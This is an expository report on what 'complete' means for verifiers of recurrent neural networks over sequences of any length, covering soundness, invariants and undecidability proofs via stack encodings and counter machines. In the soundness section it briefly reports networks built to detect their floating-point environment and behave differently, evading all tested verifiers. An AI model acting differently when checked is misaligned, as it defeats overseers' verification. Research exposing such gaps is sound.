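# What completeness can mean when verifying recurrent neural networks over sequences of any length

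## Recurrent networks, sequences of any length, and the word "complete"

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network meets a stated requirement, called a *property*, rather than just test it, as is usual. A property usually pairs a set of allowed inputs with a set of acceptable outputs, and it holds if every allowed input leads to an acceptable output. Robustness is the common example. An image classifier is robust around a photograph if it gives the same label to every picture within a small distance of that photograph. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and tries to determine whether the property holds.

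Most verifiers deal with feed-forward networks, which turn one input of fixed size into one output. Some of these verifiers are called "complete", and for feed-forward networks the word causes little confusion, because a verifier that provides one of the guarantees it covers generally provides the others. When the input is a sequence with no maximum length, a verifier can provide some of these guarantees without the others, so the word becomes much less clear.

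### Recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. This suits it to speech and text, where an item depends on what came before, and to controllers that must run indefinitely.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines the simplest kind, the Elman network, by an update equation and an output equation. Write x(t) for the input at step t, h(t) for the hidden state after it and y(t) for the output. Then

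h(t) = f(W·h(t−1) + U·x(t) + b)

y(t) = g(V·h(t) + c)

Here W, U and V are weight matrices, b and c are constant vectors, f and g are activation functions, and h(0) is a fixed starting state. The weights do not depend on t, so the same finite description gives an output for a sequence of any length. A common choice for f is the ReLU function max(0, z), which makes the update piecewise-linear, meaning it has finitely many linear pieces.

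Bollig also treats the network as an automaton, a machine that moves from state to state as inputs arrive. An ordinary finite automaton has finitely many states, but a recurrent network has infinitely many because its states are vectors of real numbers. This causes much of the difficulty in verifying these networks.

A toy network from Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, has one hidden unit, which is also its output:

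h(t) = max(0, h(t−1) + x(t)), with h(0) = 0.

The inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 take the state to 0.5, then 2, then 1, then max(0, 1 − 3) = 0. After the fourth input the network is back in its starting state, so its later behavior cannot depend on those four inputs.

### One length and every length

Let X be the set of inputs allowed at each step and B the set of forbidden outputs. The unbounded safety property is the claim that

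for every t ≥ 1 and all x(1), …, x(t) in X, the output y(t) is not in B.

The corresponding claim for a horizon k, the largest length considered, replaces "every t ≥ 1" with "every t from 1 to k".

One of the two claims can be true and the other false for the same network. Jacoby and colleagues let the inputs of the toy network range from −3 to 3 and ask whether its output can reach 16 within five steps. Each input adds at most 3, so the state is at most 15 after five steps and the output cannot reach 16. But six inputs of 3 bring the state to 18. A verifier that returned "holds" for horizon 5 would therefore be right, but its verdict would not cover longer sequences.

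For a fixed horizon k, the unknowns are k input vectors. Copying the network k times and feeding each copy's state into the next gives a feed-forward network, which existing verifiers can handle. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) prove in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* that an algorithm can settle every such bounded question for piecewise-linear systems. Bollig shows that no algorithm can settle every unbounded question for ReLU networks with rational weights.

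Refuting an unbounded property takes a single bad sequence, and any bad sequence has some finite length. Proving one takes an argument that covers all lengths at once. The standard tool is an inductive invariant, a set I of hidden states that meets two conditions:

- the starting state h(0) is in I;
- whenever h is in I and x is an allowed input, the next state is in I too.

The network never leaves I, by induction on the length of the sequence. If no state in I produces a forbidden output, the property holds for every length, and the proof requires checking only one step of the network. Suppose the toy network receives only inputs between −3 and 0. Then the set {0} is an invariant, since max(0, 0 + x) = 0 for each of those inputs. This proves that the output never exceeds 0, so it never reaches 16.

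If the starting state is safe, every true safety property has an invariant that proves it, namely the set of all states the network can reach. But it is hard to find an invariant that a program can write down and check. Jacoby and colleagues note that discovering suitable invariants automatically is typically undecidable, so verifiers usually search only among sets of a fixed form.

### Sound

A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "holds". A verifier may also return "unknown", and one that always does so is still sound.

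Soundness also depends on whether we mean the network as a function on real numbers or the network as a computer runs it. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that a verifier can be sound for the real-valued function and wrong about the deployed program, because floating-point results depend on the precision and the order of operations. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes out as 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. They built networks that use such discrepancies to detect where they are running and change their behaviour, and every verifier they tested failed to catch them. A claim that a verifier is sound or complete should therefore specify the arithmetic it covers.

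### Four meanings of "complete"

In the strongest sense, a complete verifier always finishes and always gives the right answer. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines completeness as requiring a proof or a counterexample for any neural network in finite time. The plain word "complete" is best kept for this decision sense. Completeness is always relative to a stated class of instances, such as all ReLU networks with linear constraints on inputs and outputs, and a verifier may be complete for one class but not for a slightly larger one.

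Szász and colleagues use a weaker definition, under which a verifier is complete if it returns "true" for every property that is true. This report calls such a verifier proof-complete. They point out that even a heuristic search for adversarial inputs meets this condition if it returns "true" whenever it finds none, because a true property has no adversarial inputs to find. But the same search also returns "true" for many false properties, so proof-completeness is useful only in a verifier that is also sound.

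Conversely, a refutation-complete verifier eventually reports every property that fails. For a recurrent network with piecewise-linear updates, a simple refutation-complete procedure is to decide whether the property holds at length 1, then length 2, and so on, stopping at the first violation. If the property fails, it fails at some length that the procedure eventually reaches, but if it holds, the procedure never stops.

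Program analysis, the field that builds tools for finding errors in software, uses "complete" differently, to mean that a tool raises no false alarms. In *Soundness and completeness*, Meyer calls an analysis sound if it reports all errors and complete if it reports only errors. This usage has spread to neural networks. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, calls a verifier complete if it never rejects a case in which nothing undesirable happens. Hosseini and colleagues describe one of their search procedures as complete because its "false" verdicts are always right, although it may also return "unknown".

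Four cases arise when a verifier returns a definite verdict:

| | The property holds | The property fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier returns "holds"** | correct proof | missed violation |
| **Verifier returns "violated"** | false alarm | real violation found |

Soundness means that the "missed violation" cell stays empty, and completeness in the program-analysis sense means that the "false alarm" cell stays empty. Both conditions only forbid mistakes, so a verifier that never gives an answer satisfies them. Proof-completeness instead requires that every property that holds ends up under "correct proof", and refutation-completeness requires that every property that fails ends up under "real violation found". Completeness in the decision sense requires both proof-completeness and refutation-completeness.

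If the verifier always returns one of the two verdicts, the distinction disappears, because a property that holds and never triggers a false alarm must then receive a correct proof. Meyer uses this step when a reader objects that logic textbooks define completeness the other way round, as "everything valid is provable". He replies that the two definitions are equivalent because the analyser passes any input it does not reject. This is true for an analyser that always passes or rejects.

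Verifiers for sequences of any length often return "unknown" or run until somebody stops them, instead of proving or refuting the property. The table covers neither outcome. A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound and would raise no false alarms, so it would count as sound and complete in the program-analysis sense, even though it would never prove or refute anything.

A verifier that can run forever may still count as complete. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey of feed-forward methods, splits the decision sense of completeness into parts. It calls a verifier complete if it never returns "unknown" and its "violated" verdicts are always correct, and it treats termination as a separate requirement. The separation makes no difference for the methods in the survey, which all terminate. Under the same definitions, the length-by-length search is complete,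 because it never returns "unknown" and its "violated" verdicts are correct. It is also sound, because it never returns "holds". But it is not guaranteed to terminate, and for recurrent networks nearly all the difficulty lies in meeting that requirement.

### Decidable and semi-decidable

In computability theory, a class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if some algorithm answers every question in the class correctly in finite time. It is semi-decidable if some algorithm confirms the answer in finite time whenever it is yes, but may run forever when it is no.

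The halting problem is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. It is semi-decidable, because if the program stops, running it eventually confirms this, but a program that never stops can be run forever without the run revealing that. Turing proved that the problem is not decidable. The opposite question, whether a program runs forever, is not even semi-decidable. If it were, one could alternate between the steps of the two confirming algorithms until one of them finished, as one must, and halting would be decidable.

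A verifier that is complete in the decision sense for some class of instances can exist only if that class is decidable. Meyer observes that the undecidability of halting rules out an analyser that is right about every program, but not one that is right about a great many. For example, a loop stops if its exit condition is true from the start, and runs forever if that condition can never become true. Similarly, an undecidable class of verification questions can contain a smaller decidable class, and most of the work on recurrent networks consists of choosing that smaller class. Even when a class is decidable, verification can be slow. Verifying feed-forward ReLU networks under linear constraints is decidable but NP-complete, and the known methods can take time exponential in the size of the network.

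### The averaging unit

One very small network is enough to tell the different notions of completeness apart. The averaging unit starts at h(0) = 0 and moves halfway towards each input:

h(t) = (h(t−1) + x(t)) / 2, with every x(t) between 0 and 1.

The unit's state is never negative, and applying max(0, ·) to the right-hand side therefore changes nothing, so the unit is a ReLU network with both weights equal to one half. The property to verify is that h(t) stays below 1 for every t.

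Feed it nothing but ones. The state goes 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, and the gap to 1 halves at every step, because 1 − (h + 1)/2 = (1 − h)/2. The gap starts at 1, so after t steps it is 2^(−t), and

h(t) = 1 − 2^(−t).

The constant sequence of ones produces the highest possible state at each length, because a larger input or a larger previous state gives a larger next state. That highest state is always below 1, so over the real numbers the property holds at every length. An invariant gives a shorter proof. The set of all h with 0 ≤ h < 1 is invariant because the average of h and x is below 1 whenever h is below 1 and x is at most 1.

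The property holds with no margin, though, because the reachable states come arbitrarily close to the forbidden region without entering it. If the limit were 0.999 instead of 1, the property would fail at the tenth step, where the state can reach 1 − 1/1024, about 0.99902. With a limit of 0.999999, it would fail at the twentieth. Any limit below 1 fails at some finite length.

That makes the unit a useful test for each of the restricted kinds of completeness that verifiers for recurrent networks offer:

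- Completeness up to a horizon delivers a correct "holds" for the averaging unit at any length one cares to name, and leaves the next length open.
- Completeness for fixed-precision arithmetic rests on the fact that a network with finitely many storable states is a finite-state system, for which exhaustive exploration is sound and complete, as *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) explains of model checking, but the verdict then concerns the rounded network, whose state may reach 1.
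- Completeness relative to a template guarantees a proof whenever an invariant of a prescribed form exists, so for the averaging unit everything depends on whether the form allows an interval that excludes its own endpoint.
- Completeness with a margin covers only properties that hold or fail with some room to spare, and the averaging unit has none.

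## Why no verifier can settle every case when weights are rational or real

A short induction settles the averaging unit, but no program can find such an argument for every recurrent network. A network with rational weights can carry out any computation that a computer with unlimited memory can. A verifier that settled every unbounded safety property would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag presented their simulation of such a computer in 1992 and published the full account, *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, in 1995. Their main idea was to store unlimited memory in a single hidden unit.

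### A stack of bits in one number

The memory takes the form of a stack, a list of bits that a program can change only at its top. The program can push a new bit on, read the top bit, pop the top bit off, or test whether the stack is empty. Let u1 be the top bit, u2 the bit below it, and so on down to un. The whole stack becomes the number

q = (2·u1 + 1)/4 + (2·u2 + 1)/16 + … + (2·un + 1)/4^n.

The stack of bits is encoded as a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 for each 0 bit and the digit 3 for each 1 bit. The empty stack has the value 0. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) use the same encoding in *Iterated Narrow Networks* and trace it to a 1991 paper by Siegelmann and Sontag.

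The top bit determines the range of q. If it is 0, q is at least 1/4, and it stays below 1/2 because the lower digits together add less than 1/4. If it is 1, q is at least 3/4 and below 1.

Siegelmann and Sontag's hidden units apply the saturated linear function sat, which leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, turns negative numbers into 0 and turns numbers above 1 into 1. With it, the stack operations are:

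- non-empty(q) = sat(4q), which is 0 for the empty stack and 1 for any other, since the smallest non-empty value is 1/4;
- top(q) = sat(4q − 2), which is 0 when q is below 1/2 and 1 when q is at least 3/4;
- pop(q) = sat(4q − 2·top(q) − 1);
- push(q, b) = sat(q/4 + b/2 + 1/4), where b is the new bit.

Pushing b divides q by 4, which moves every digit one place to the right, and then adds (2b + 1)/4, which puts the new digit 2b + 1 in the first place. Popping multiplies q by 4, which moves the first digit to the left of the point, and then subtracts that digit.

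The stack "10", with 1 on top, has the value 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. Its top bit is sat(13/4 − 2) = sat(5/4) = 1. Popping gives sat(13/4 − 2 − 1) = 1/4, the value of the stack "0". The top bit is now sat(1 − 2) = 0, and popping again gives sat(1 − 0 − 1) = 0, the empty stack. Pushing a 1 back onto the stack "0" gives 1/16 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 13/16 again.

A ReLU network can do all this as well, because

sat(z) = max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1).

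For z = 5/4, the right-hand side is 5/4 − 1/4 = 1. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, use this identity to replace each saturated unit with a pair of ReLU units. The next update already takes weighted sums of the units, so it can subtract one unit of each pair from the other. The conversion doubles the number of units and keeps every weight rational.

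### Why the encoded values need gaps between them

Ordinary binary fails as a way to encode a stack of bits as a fraction. The stacks "1" and "10" would both have the value 1/2. A more serious problem is reading the top bit. The stack with a 0 on top of n ones has the value 1/2 − 2^(−(n+1)), while the stack "1" has the value 1/2. A unit that reads the top bit must output 0 for the former and 1 for the latter, so its output must rise by 1 over a distance of 2^(−(n+1)). The required slope grows without limit as n grows, but the slope of a ReLU network with fixed weights is bounded, so the network gets the top bit wrong for long enough stacks.

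With the digits 1 and 3 in base 4, no stack has a value between 1/2 and 3/4. The function sat(4q − 2) rises from 0 to 1 across exactly that gap. A slope of 4 is therefore enough for stacks of every height, and the network needs no discontinuous function.

The gaps do not protect the computation from rounding. Each pop multiplies the stored number, and any error in it, by 4. An error of one millionth exceeds 1/4, the width of the gap, after nine pops. Bournez and colleagues point out that an approximate simulation of k steps needs a precision of about 4^(−k), so one fixed approximate network cannot simulate a machine for an unlimited time. The construction therefore needs exact arithmetic on numbers of unlimited length and does not carry over to networks that round every value to a fixed number of bits.

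### Two stacks and a finite control

A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a finite set of states and an endless tape of cells. At each step it reads the cell under its head, and its state and the symbol it reads determine what it writes, which way the head moves and which state comes next. Two stacks can hold the tape. The left stack holds the cells to the left of the head, with the nearest on top, and the right stack holds the cell under the head and everything to its right. To move the head right, the machine pops a bit off the right stack and pushes the bit it has written onto the left one. An empty stack represents blank tape. Each step of the machine takes a few stack operations, which can be sequenced using extra states, so each stack only needs to do one thing at a time: stay as it is, pop, push 0 or push 1.

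The network has one unit for each state of the machine, which equals 1 when the machine is in that state and 0 otherwise. Each round of the simulation takes three updates.

1. The network computes top and non-empty for both stacks and copies the stacks and the state units.
2. It has one unit for each rule of the machine. A rule applies in one state i and for one pattern of results in the four tests. Its unit computes sat(s_i + m − 4), where s_i is the unit for state i and m is the number of tests that match the pattern. This is a linear expression, because a test that should come out 0 contributes 1 minus its result. The unit equals 1 if the machine is in state i and all four tests match, and 0 otherwise.
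3. For each stack and each of the four operations, a unit computes sat(v + g − 1), where v is the result of that operation and g is 1 if the active rule calls for it and 0 if not. When g is 1 the unit holds v, and when g is 0 it holds 0, because v never exceeds 1. The four units for a stack add up to its new value. The unit for each new state is the sum of the rule units that lead to it.

The three groups of units take turns carrying out the computation in a fixed cycle, one group per update. The state and stack units of the other two groups stay at 0, because a rule unit can become positive only if a state unit is active.

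All the weights are small rational numbers, such as 4, −2 and 1/4, and a program can compute them from the machine's rules. The network starts with the unit for the machine's initial state at 1 and its stacks holding the machine's input. It needs no further input, so the set X of allowed inputs can contain just 0. The unit for the halting state reaches 1 if the machine halts and stays at 0 forever if it does not. The unbounded safety property "the halt unit never reaches 1" therefore holds exactly when the machine runs forever. A verifier that was complete in the decision sense for ReLU networks with rational weights would decide, for every machine, whether it runs forever, which no algorithm can do.

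Limiting the number of hidden units does not help unless the limit is small. Chen and colleagues report that Siegelmann and Sontag's network with 886 hidden units can simulate any Turing machine, at one network update per machine step. The starting state encodes the program, and the weights never change. Bournez and colleagues iterate a ReLU block that has at most four units in each layer and is as deep as the machine requires. They prove that it is undecidable whether a starting state in one given region ever leads into another. Their proof for this unbounded question starts from a single, correctly encoded point. In their questions with a time limit, the network may start anywhere in a larger region, and nearly all points in an ordinary box of starting states encode no stack. To handle such points, they add a coordinate that becomes positive, and stays positive, as soon as the simulation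 reads a digit other than 1 or 3.

### An earlier proof and the step function

In *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) proved a similar theorem for a neural network without memory. The network chooses actions in an environment whose state follows piecewise-linear rules, and that state serves as the memory. The conference paper only sketches the proof, in which the environment's state encodes a Turing machine with tape symbols 0, 1 and 2, and piecewise-linear functions update that state.

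In a footnote to their own undecidability proof, Hosseini and colleagues reject the full version of this argument. It relies on the claim that a ReLU network can compute floor(x), the integer part of x, for all x between 0 and 3. They correctly object that this is impossible, because floor jumps at every integer and no finite combination of continuous functions can produce a jump.

But the proof does not need floor for all x. It stores each half of the tape as a decimal fraction whose digits are the tape symbols, and it reads the top symbol by multiplying by 10 and taking the integer part. The only digits are 0, 1 and 2, so the number x that it must round down always lies between 0 and 2/9, between 1 and 11/9, or between 2 and 20/9. On those values the continuous function

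sat(3x − 1) + sat(3x − 4)

agrees with floor(x). For x up to 2/9 both terms are 0. For x from 1 to 11/9 the left term is 1 and the right term is 0, and for x from 2 upwards both are 1. At x = 1.5 the function gives 1.5 where floor gives 1, but no tape ever produces that number. The unused digits 3 to 9 leave the same kind of gap as the unused digits in base 4. So the theorem and the construction both survive, and only the claim about floor on the whole interval has to go.

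The proof by Hosseini and colleagues also has a gap that is easy to close. It needs the question of whether an output of a recurrent network ever exceeds a threshold c between 0 and 1 to be undecidable, and cites a theorem by Chen and colleagues for this. But that theorem is about the probability that a network assigns to a whole string, which is a product over all steps, not an output at one step. Another result in the same paper closes the gap. For every Turing machine, Chen and colleagues construct a ReLU network with two units whose difference is 1 at step T if the machine halts after T steps, and 0 at all other times. Deciding whether this difference ever exceeds c is therefore equivalent to deciding whether the machine halts.

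### Violations can be confirmed, but safety cannot

Even though the problem is undecidable, a verifier can still be guaranteed to find a counterexample whenever a property fails. Suppose the weights are rational, the units are piecewise-linear, and linear inequalities with rational coefficients describe the allowed inputs and the forbidden outputs. Then the length-by-length search is refutation-complete, so whether a property fails is semi-decidable.

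No sound verifier can eventually return "holds" for every true property of this class. Suppose one could, and call it V. On false properties, V may return "unknown" or run forever. We could then alternate the steps of V with those of the length-by-length search, as in the earlier argument about programs that run forever. Either V would eventually return "holds", which is correct because V is sound, or the search would find a violation. Together they would decide every case, including the halt unit, which is impossible, so V does not exist.

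The argument assumes that V is sound, but it does not depend on how V works or how long it runs. Better solvers and faster hardware can let a sound verifier prove more properties, but they cannot let it prove every property that holds.

For any particular sound verifier V, it is even possible to construct a true property that V never proves. Write a program M that does the following:

1. It obtains a copy of its own code, which a standard theorem of computability theory (Kleene's recursion theorem) allows.
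2. It builds the network that simulates M.
3. It runs V on the property that this network's halt unit never reaches 1.
4. It halts if V returns "holds", and otherwise runs forever.

If V returned "holds", M would halt and the halt unit would reach 1, so the property would be false. V is sound, so it does not return "holds". M therefore never halts, and the property is true. Anyone who trusts V's soundness knows that the property holds, and could add the network to V as a special case. The extended verifier would also be sound, but the same construction applied to it would produce another true property that it never proves.

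This limits proofs by invariant too, because the set of all reachable states may have no simple description. A program can list every set described by a finite number of linear inequalities with rational coefficients, joined by "and" and "or". It can check whether each set is an invariant that excludes the forbidden outputs, since each check involves only one step of the network. If every true property had such an invariant, the program would be sound and proof-complete, which is impossible. So some safe ReLU networks have no invariant of this kind that proves them safe.

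The guarantee that a search can confirm every violation relies on the units being piecewise-linear. For smooth activation functions such as tanh, Bournez and colleagues note that exact verification leads to constraints whose decidability depends on contested hypotheses, even for networks without recurrence. A search can still confirm a violation whose output lies strictly inside the forbidden set, by trying rational inputs and computing the outputs to increasing precision, but it may never recognise one whose output lies only on the set's boundary.

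### Undecidable questions about language models

The theorem might not apply to recurrent networks in practical use, because they do not get unlimited time to compute after their input ends. Chen and colleagues studied one such network, the single-layer ReLU network used as a language model. It reads a string one symbol at a time and, at each step, assigns a probability to every possible next symbol, including a marker that ends the string. It computes these probabilities with softmax, which exponentiates each symbol's score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The weight of a string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols and of the end marker, and the network stops when the string ends.

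The problem remains undecidable because the questions concern strings of every length, and a longer string gives the network more steps. Chen and colleagues use strings made of a single letter, a. In one construction, they attach three extra units to a network that simulates a Turing machine. The first counts the steps, and its count raises the letter's score and lowers the end marker's, so the string becomes less likely to end with each step. If the machine halts, the second unit switches to 1 and stays there, which makes the third grow by 3 at every step. The third unit's value is added to the end marker's score, which overtakes the letter's at roughly step 3T, where T is the machine's running time. The model's strings therefore end with probability 1 if the machine halts, and most likely never end if it does not.

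They prove four questions undecidable. In each, the answer reveals whether the machine halts:

| Question | If the machine never halts | If the machine halts |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: do the weights of all finite strings add up to 1? | They add up to less than 0.15 | They add up to 1 |
| Best string: does any string have a weight above c? | Every string stays below 0.12 | Some string has a weight of at least 0.25 |
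| Equivalence: do two networks give every string the same weight? | The network matches one that always gives the letter and the end marker probability 1/2 | The probabilities differ at step T |
| Minimisation: can a network with at most n hidden units replace this one? | Yes, even with n = 0 | Not with n = 0 |

The equivalence and minimisation results use a simpler network, in which the difference of the two halt units is the score of the end marker. The best-string question is closest to verification because "no string has a weight above c" is a claim about sequences of every length, like an unbounded safety property. A developer might want to prove such a bound for a string that the model should never favour.

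The best-string question becomes decidable for consistent networks. Chen and colleagues' algorithm lists all strings, computes their weights, and keeps a running total. It answers yes if it finds a string with weight above c. If the total exceeds 1 − c first, it answers no, because the remaining strings have a combined weight below c. For a consistent network the total approaches 1, so one of these must happen, although the length of the best string has no computable bound.

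The algorithm is complete in the decision sense for consistent networks. But consistency is undecidable, so in general a user cannot check whether a network is consistent. On an inconsistent network the total may never reach 1 − c, so the algorithm may run forever. A completeness claim for a restricted class is most useful when an algorithm can tell which networks belong to the class.

### A Rice-type theorem, and the networks it covers

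A property of programs is extensional if it depends only on the function a program computes, not on how the program computes it. It is nontrivial if some programs have it and others do not. By Rice's theorem, every nontrivial extensional property of programs is undecidable. Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove the same for what they call RNN machines. One of their examples of an extensional property is robustness against small changes in the input. Running time is not extensional, because two networks can compute the same function at different speeds.

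An RNN machine is much richer than an ordinary recurrent network. It has infinitely many registers that can each store any natural number. Its program can set a register to zero, add or subtract 1, test a register and jump to another instruction, and halt. These instructions already make up an abacus machine, a model of computation as powerful as a Turing machine. Dantsin and Wolpert add three instructions for vectors: addition, multiplication by a matrix, and ReLU.

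To simulate an arbitrary program, the RNN machine decodes its input, runs the abacus instructions and encodes the result, without needing the ReLU instruction or the matrices. The undecidability theorem is therefore about general-purpose programs that can also do neural-network arithmetic, and it would hold equally for a machine without any neural operations.

The theorem is false for an Elman network, which has a fixed number of units and gives an output after every input. The property "after the one-item sequence 0, the output is 0" depends only on the function that the network computes, and some networks have it while others do not. Yet a single update with rational arithmetic is enough to check it. The RNN machine, however, may compute for an unlimited time before it gives an output, or never give one, so even its output on a single input can be impossible to determine.

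A verifier for ordinary recurrent networks can decide many extensional properties, including every bounded safety property of a ReLU network. Citing the Rice-type theorem is not enough to show that some other property is undecidable. That requires reducing the halting problem to the property for networks of fixed size, as Siegelmann and Sontag's construction does for the halt unit and Chen and colleagues do for their four questions. Dantsin and Wolpert note that their theorem does not rule out algorithms for restricted classes of networks.

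### Real weights

Allowing real weights instead of rational ones cannot make the problem decidable, since every rational number is real. It also allows networks that cannot be given to a verifier, because a verifier needs a finite description of the network. There are only countably many finite descriptions but uncountably many real numbers, so most real numbers have no finite description.

Such a network is still a well-defined mathematical object, and a powerful one. Siegelmann and Sontag proved in 1994 that recurrent networks with arbitrary real weights can compute functions that no Turing machine can. The stack encoding gives an idea of how. Number all computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, let a_i be 1 if program i halts and 0 if it does not, and form the number

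w = (2·a_1 + 1)/4 + (2·a_2 + 1)/16 + (2·a_3 + 1)/64 + …

The weight w encodes a stack of infinitely many bits, where bit i records whether program i halts. A network with this weight can decide whether program i halts by popping i − 1 bits and reading the top one. No algorithm can produce the digits of w, so the result does not show how to build such a network.

Siegelmann and Sontag also determined which problems networks with real weights can solve when time is limited. In polynomial time, these networks solve exactly the problems in the class P/poly, which an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time if it also receives a short string of advice that depends only on the length of the input. In exponential time, they can answer every yes-or-no question about finite strings of bits, including undecidable ones.

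Verification makes sense only for weights with a finite description, and what is decidable depends on the kind of description. Algebraic numbers such as √2 behave much like rational ones. Alfred Tarski's procedure decides statements about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and inequalities, so verification at each fixed sequence length remains decidable for ReLU networks with algebraic weights.

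Verification is harder when weights are given by programs that print their digits. Take a Turing machine M and let the weight v be 2^(−T) if M halts after T steps, and 0 if M never halts. A program can compute v to any number of binary places by running M for that many steps. Now let a network with one unit output v after its first step. The output is at most 0 exactly when M never halts. So for weights described this way, no algorithm can settle every question, even for sequences of length 1.

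## Which restrictions restore decidability and which do not

The stack construction uses a nonlinear update, exact arithmetic on numbers of unlimited length, and enough units to hold a machine's rules. Researchers have removed or weakened each of these, and in most cases verification over sequences of any length stays undecidable. It becomes decidable when the network has only finitely many possible states or when the input length is bounded. For purely linear networks with a fixed input, nobody knows whether the problem is decidable in general.

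### A linear update, with the run supplied as input

State space models are sequence models whose layers carry a hidden state forward by a linear rule. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, describe each layer by

h(t) = G(x(t))·h(t−1) + c(x(t))

z(t) = φ(h(t), x(t))

Here G gives a matrix, c gives a vector, and φ is a feed-forward ReLU network. The outputs z(t) of each layer are the inputs to the next. In a time-invariant model the matrix never changes, while in a diagonal model, such as Mamba, it is diagonal and may depend on the input.

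No algorithm can determine, for every time-invariant diagonal recurrent neural network, whether some input word makes it output 1. In a time-invariant diagonal layer, each hidden unit multiplies its own previous value by a fixed number and adds a term that depends on the current input.

The proof starts from the Minsky machine, which has a finite set of states and two counters that hold whole numbers. At each step the machine adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from a positive counter, or tests that a counter is zero, then moves to its next state. Marvin Minsky showed that the halting problem is undecidable even for these machines. A run can be written as a word in which each letter names an action and the state that follows. Alsmann and Lange build a three-layer model that outputs 1 exactly when its input word is a correct run ending in the halting state.

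1. The first layer adds up the actions. A letter contributes +1, −1 or 0 to each counter, so after t letters two hidden units hold the counter values that the word implies.
2. The second layer recovers the previous state of the machine. For each machine state it has a unit r(t) = r(t−1)/4 + e(t), where e(t) is 1 if the current letter names that state and 0 otherwise. Depending on e(t) and e(t−1), r(t) lies between 0 and 1/12, between 1/4 and 1/3, between 1 and 13/12, or between 5/4 and 4/3. These ranges have gaps between them, so a ReLU network can read off e(t−1). The layer then outputs 0 if the step is legal and a positive number if it is not. A step is illegal if the machine has no such rule, if it takes a counter below zero, or if it is a zero test on a counter that is not zero.
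3. The third layer adds up these error numbers. The model outputs 1 if the total is 0 and the last letter names the halting state.

Suppose a machine starts in state A, adds 1 to its first counter and goes to B. In B it subtracts 1 and stays in B if the counter is positive, and it halts if the counter is zero. The word "add, go to B; subtract, stay in B; test for zero, halt" gives the counter values 1, 0 and 0, and the model accepts it. The word "add, go to B; test for zero, halt" tests for zero when the counter holds 1, which makes the error total positive. The total can never return to 0, so the model rejects this word and every extension of it.

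The claim that no word makes the model output 1 is an unbounded safety property, and it holds exactly when the machine never halts. The linear rule inside each layer does not make verification easier, because φ applies ReLU units between the layers. The three hidden states together form the state of one recurrent network with a piecewise-linear update.

In the stack construction, the input was always 0 and the network computed every step of the machine itself. Here the input supplies the machine's whole run, and the network only checks it. The network also stores its memory in the sizes of two integers instead of the digits of a fraction.

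### Precision that grows slowly

A counter changes by at most 1 per letter, so after n letters its absolute value is at most n, and storing it takes about log2(n) bits plus a sign bit. A run of a million steps therefore needs about 21 bits per counter, whereas a million pushes onto a stack produce a fraction with two million binary digits.

Alsmann and Lange use this to strengthen their theorem, showing that the problem stays undecidable even if the model rounds every number to a precision proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Rounding affects the second layer, because its unit r(t) would need more and more digits to stay exact. But each update divides the old error by 4, whereas popping a stack multiplies it by 4, and they show that six bits are enough to recover the previous state.

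Such low precision can support any computation because the machine can use more steps instead. A counter machine can store a stack as the size of a number, so pushing one bit roughly doubles the number and takes correspondingly many steps. The run becomes enormously long, but a run that halts is still finite, and an unbounded safety property covers every finite length. If the number of bits is fixed in advance, the counters cannot keep growing. Alsmann and Lange prove that the question is decidable in this case, and also when the input length is limited.

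Not every recurrent network can count this way. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, compared several architectures at finite precision, with computation time proportional to the input length. LSTMs, a common type of gated recurrent network, and Elman networks with ReLU units can easily count. GRUs, another gated type, and Elman networks with squashing activations such as tanh are strictly weaker.

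A squashing activation keeps each hidden value in a fixed interval, which contains only finitely many values at fixed precision. With exact arithmetic, bounding the values does not restore decidability, because Siegelmann and Sontag's networks can simulate any Turing machine with units that stay between 0 and 1.

### Fixed precision with growing memory

Fixed precision is not enough for decidability if the network can gain memory as it runs. Chung and Siegelmann (2021), in *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks*, attach two stacks to a recurrent network. Each stack entry has fixed precision, but the stacks can grow without limit.

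The network simulates a Turing machine by keeping the symbols nearest the head in its own units and the rest of the tape in the stacks. Each tape unit or stack entry holds at most p symbols, where p can be as small as 2. When the unit for one side of the tape is full, the network pushes its contents onto that side's stack. When the unit is empty, the network pops an entry from the stack. Separate units count the symbols in the tape units to determine when to push or pop. The k-th entry from the top cannot change until the machine has taken at least k·p steps. Three network updates simulate one machine step.

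For a Turing machine with s states and g tape symbols, the construction needs 2g + ⌈log2 s⌉ + s·g + 19 units. A known universal machine, which can run any program written on its tape, has 6 states and 4 symbols, so it needs 8 + 3 + 24 + 19 = 54 units. The halting problem therefore reduces to questions about one fixed 54-unit network started with different memory contents.

Chung and Siegelmann also give a version without stacks, in which two units have unlimited precision. It needs only 40 units, compared with 886 in the earlier universal network. Keeping the networks this small slows the simulation, and both versions, with and without stacks, may take on the order of T^6 steps to simulate a machine that runs for T steps.

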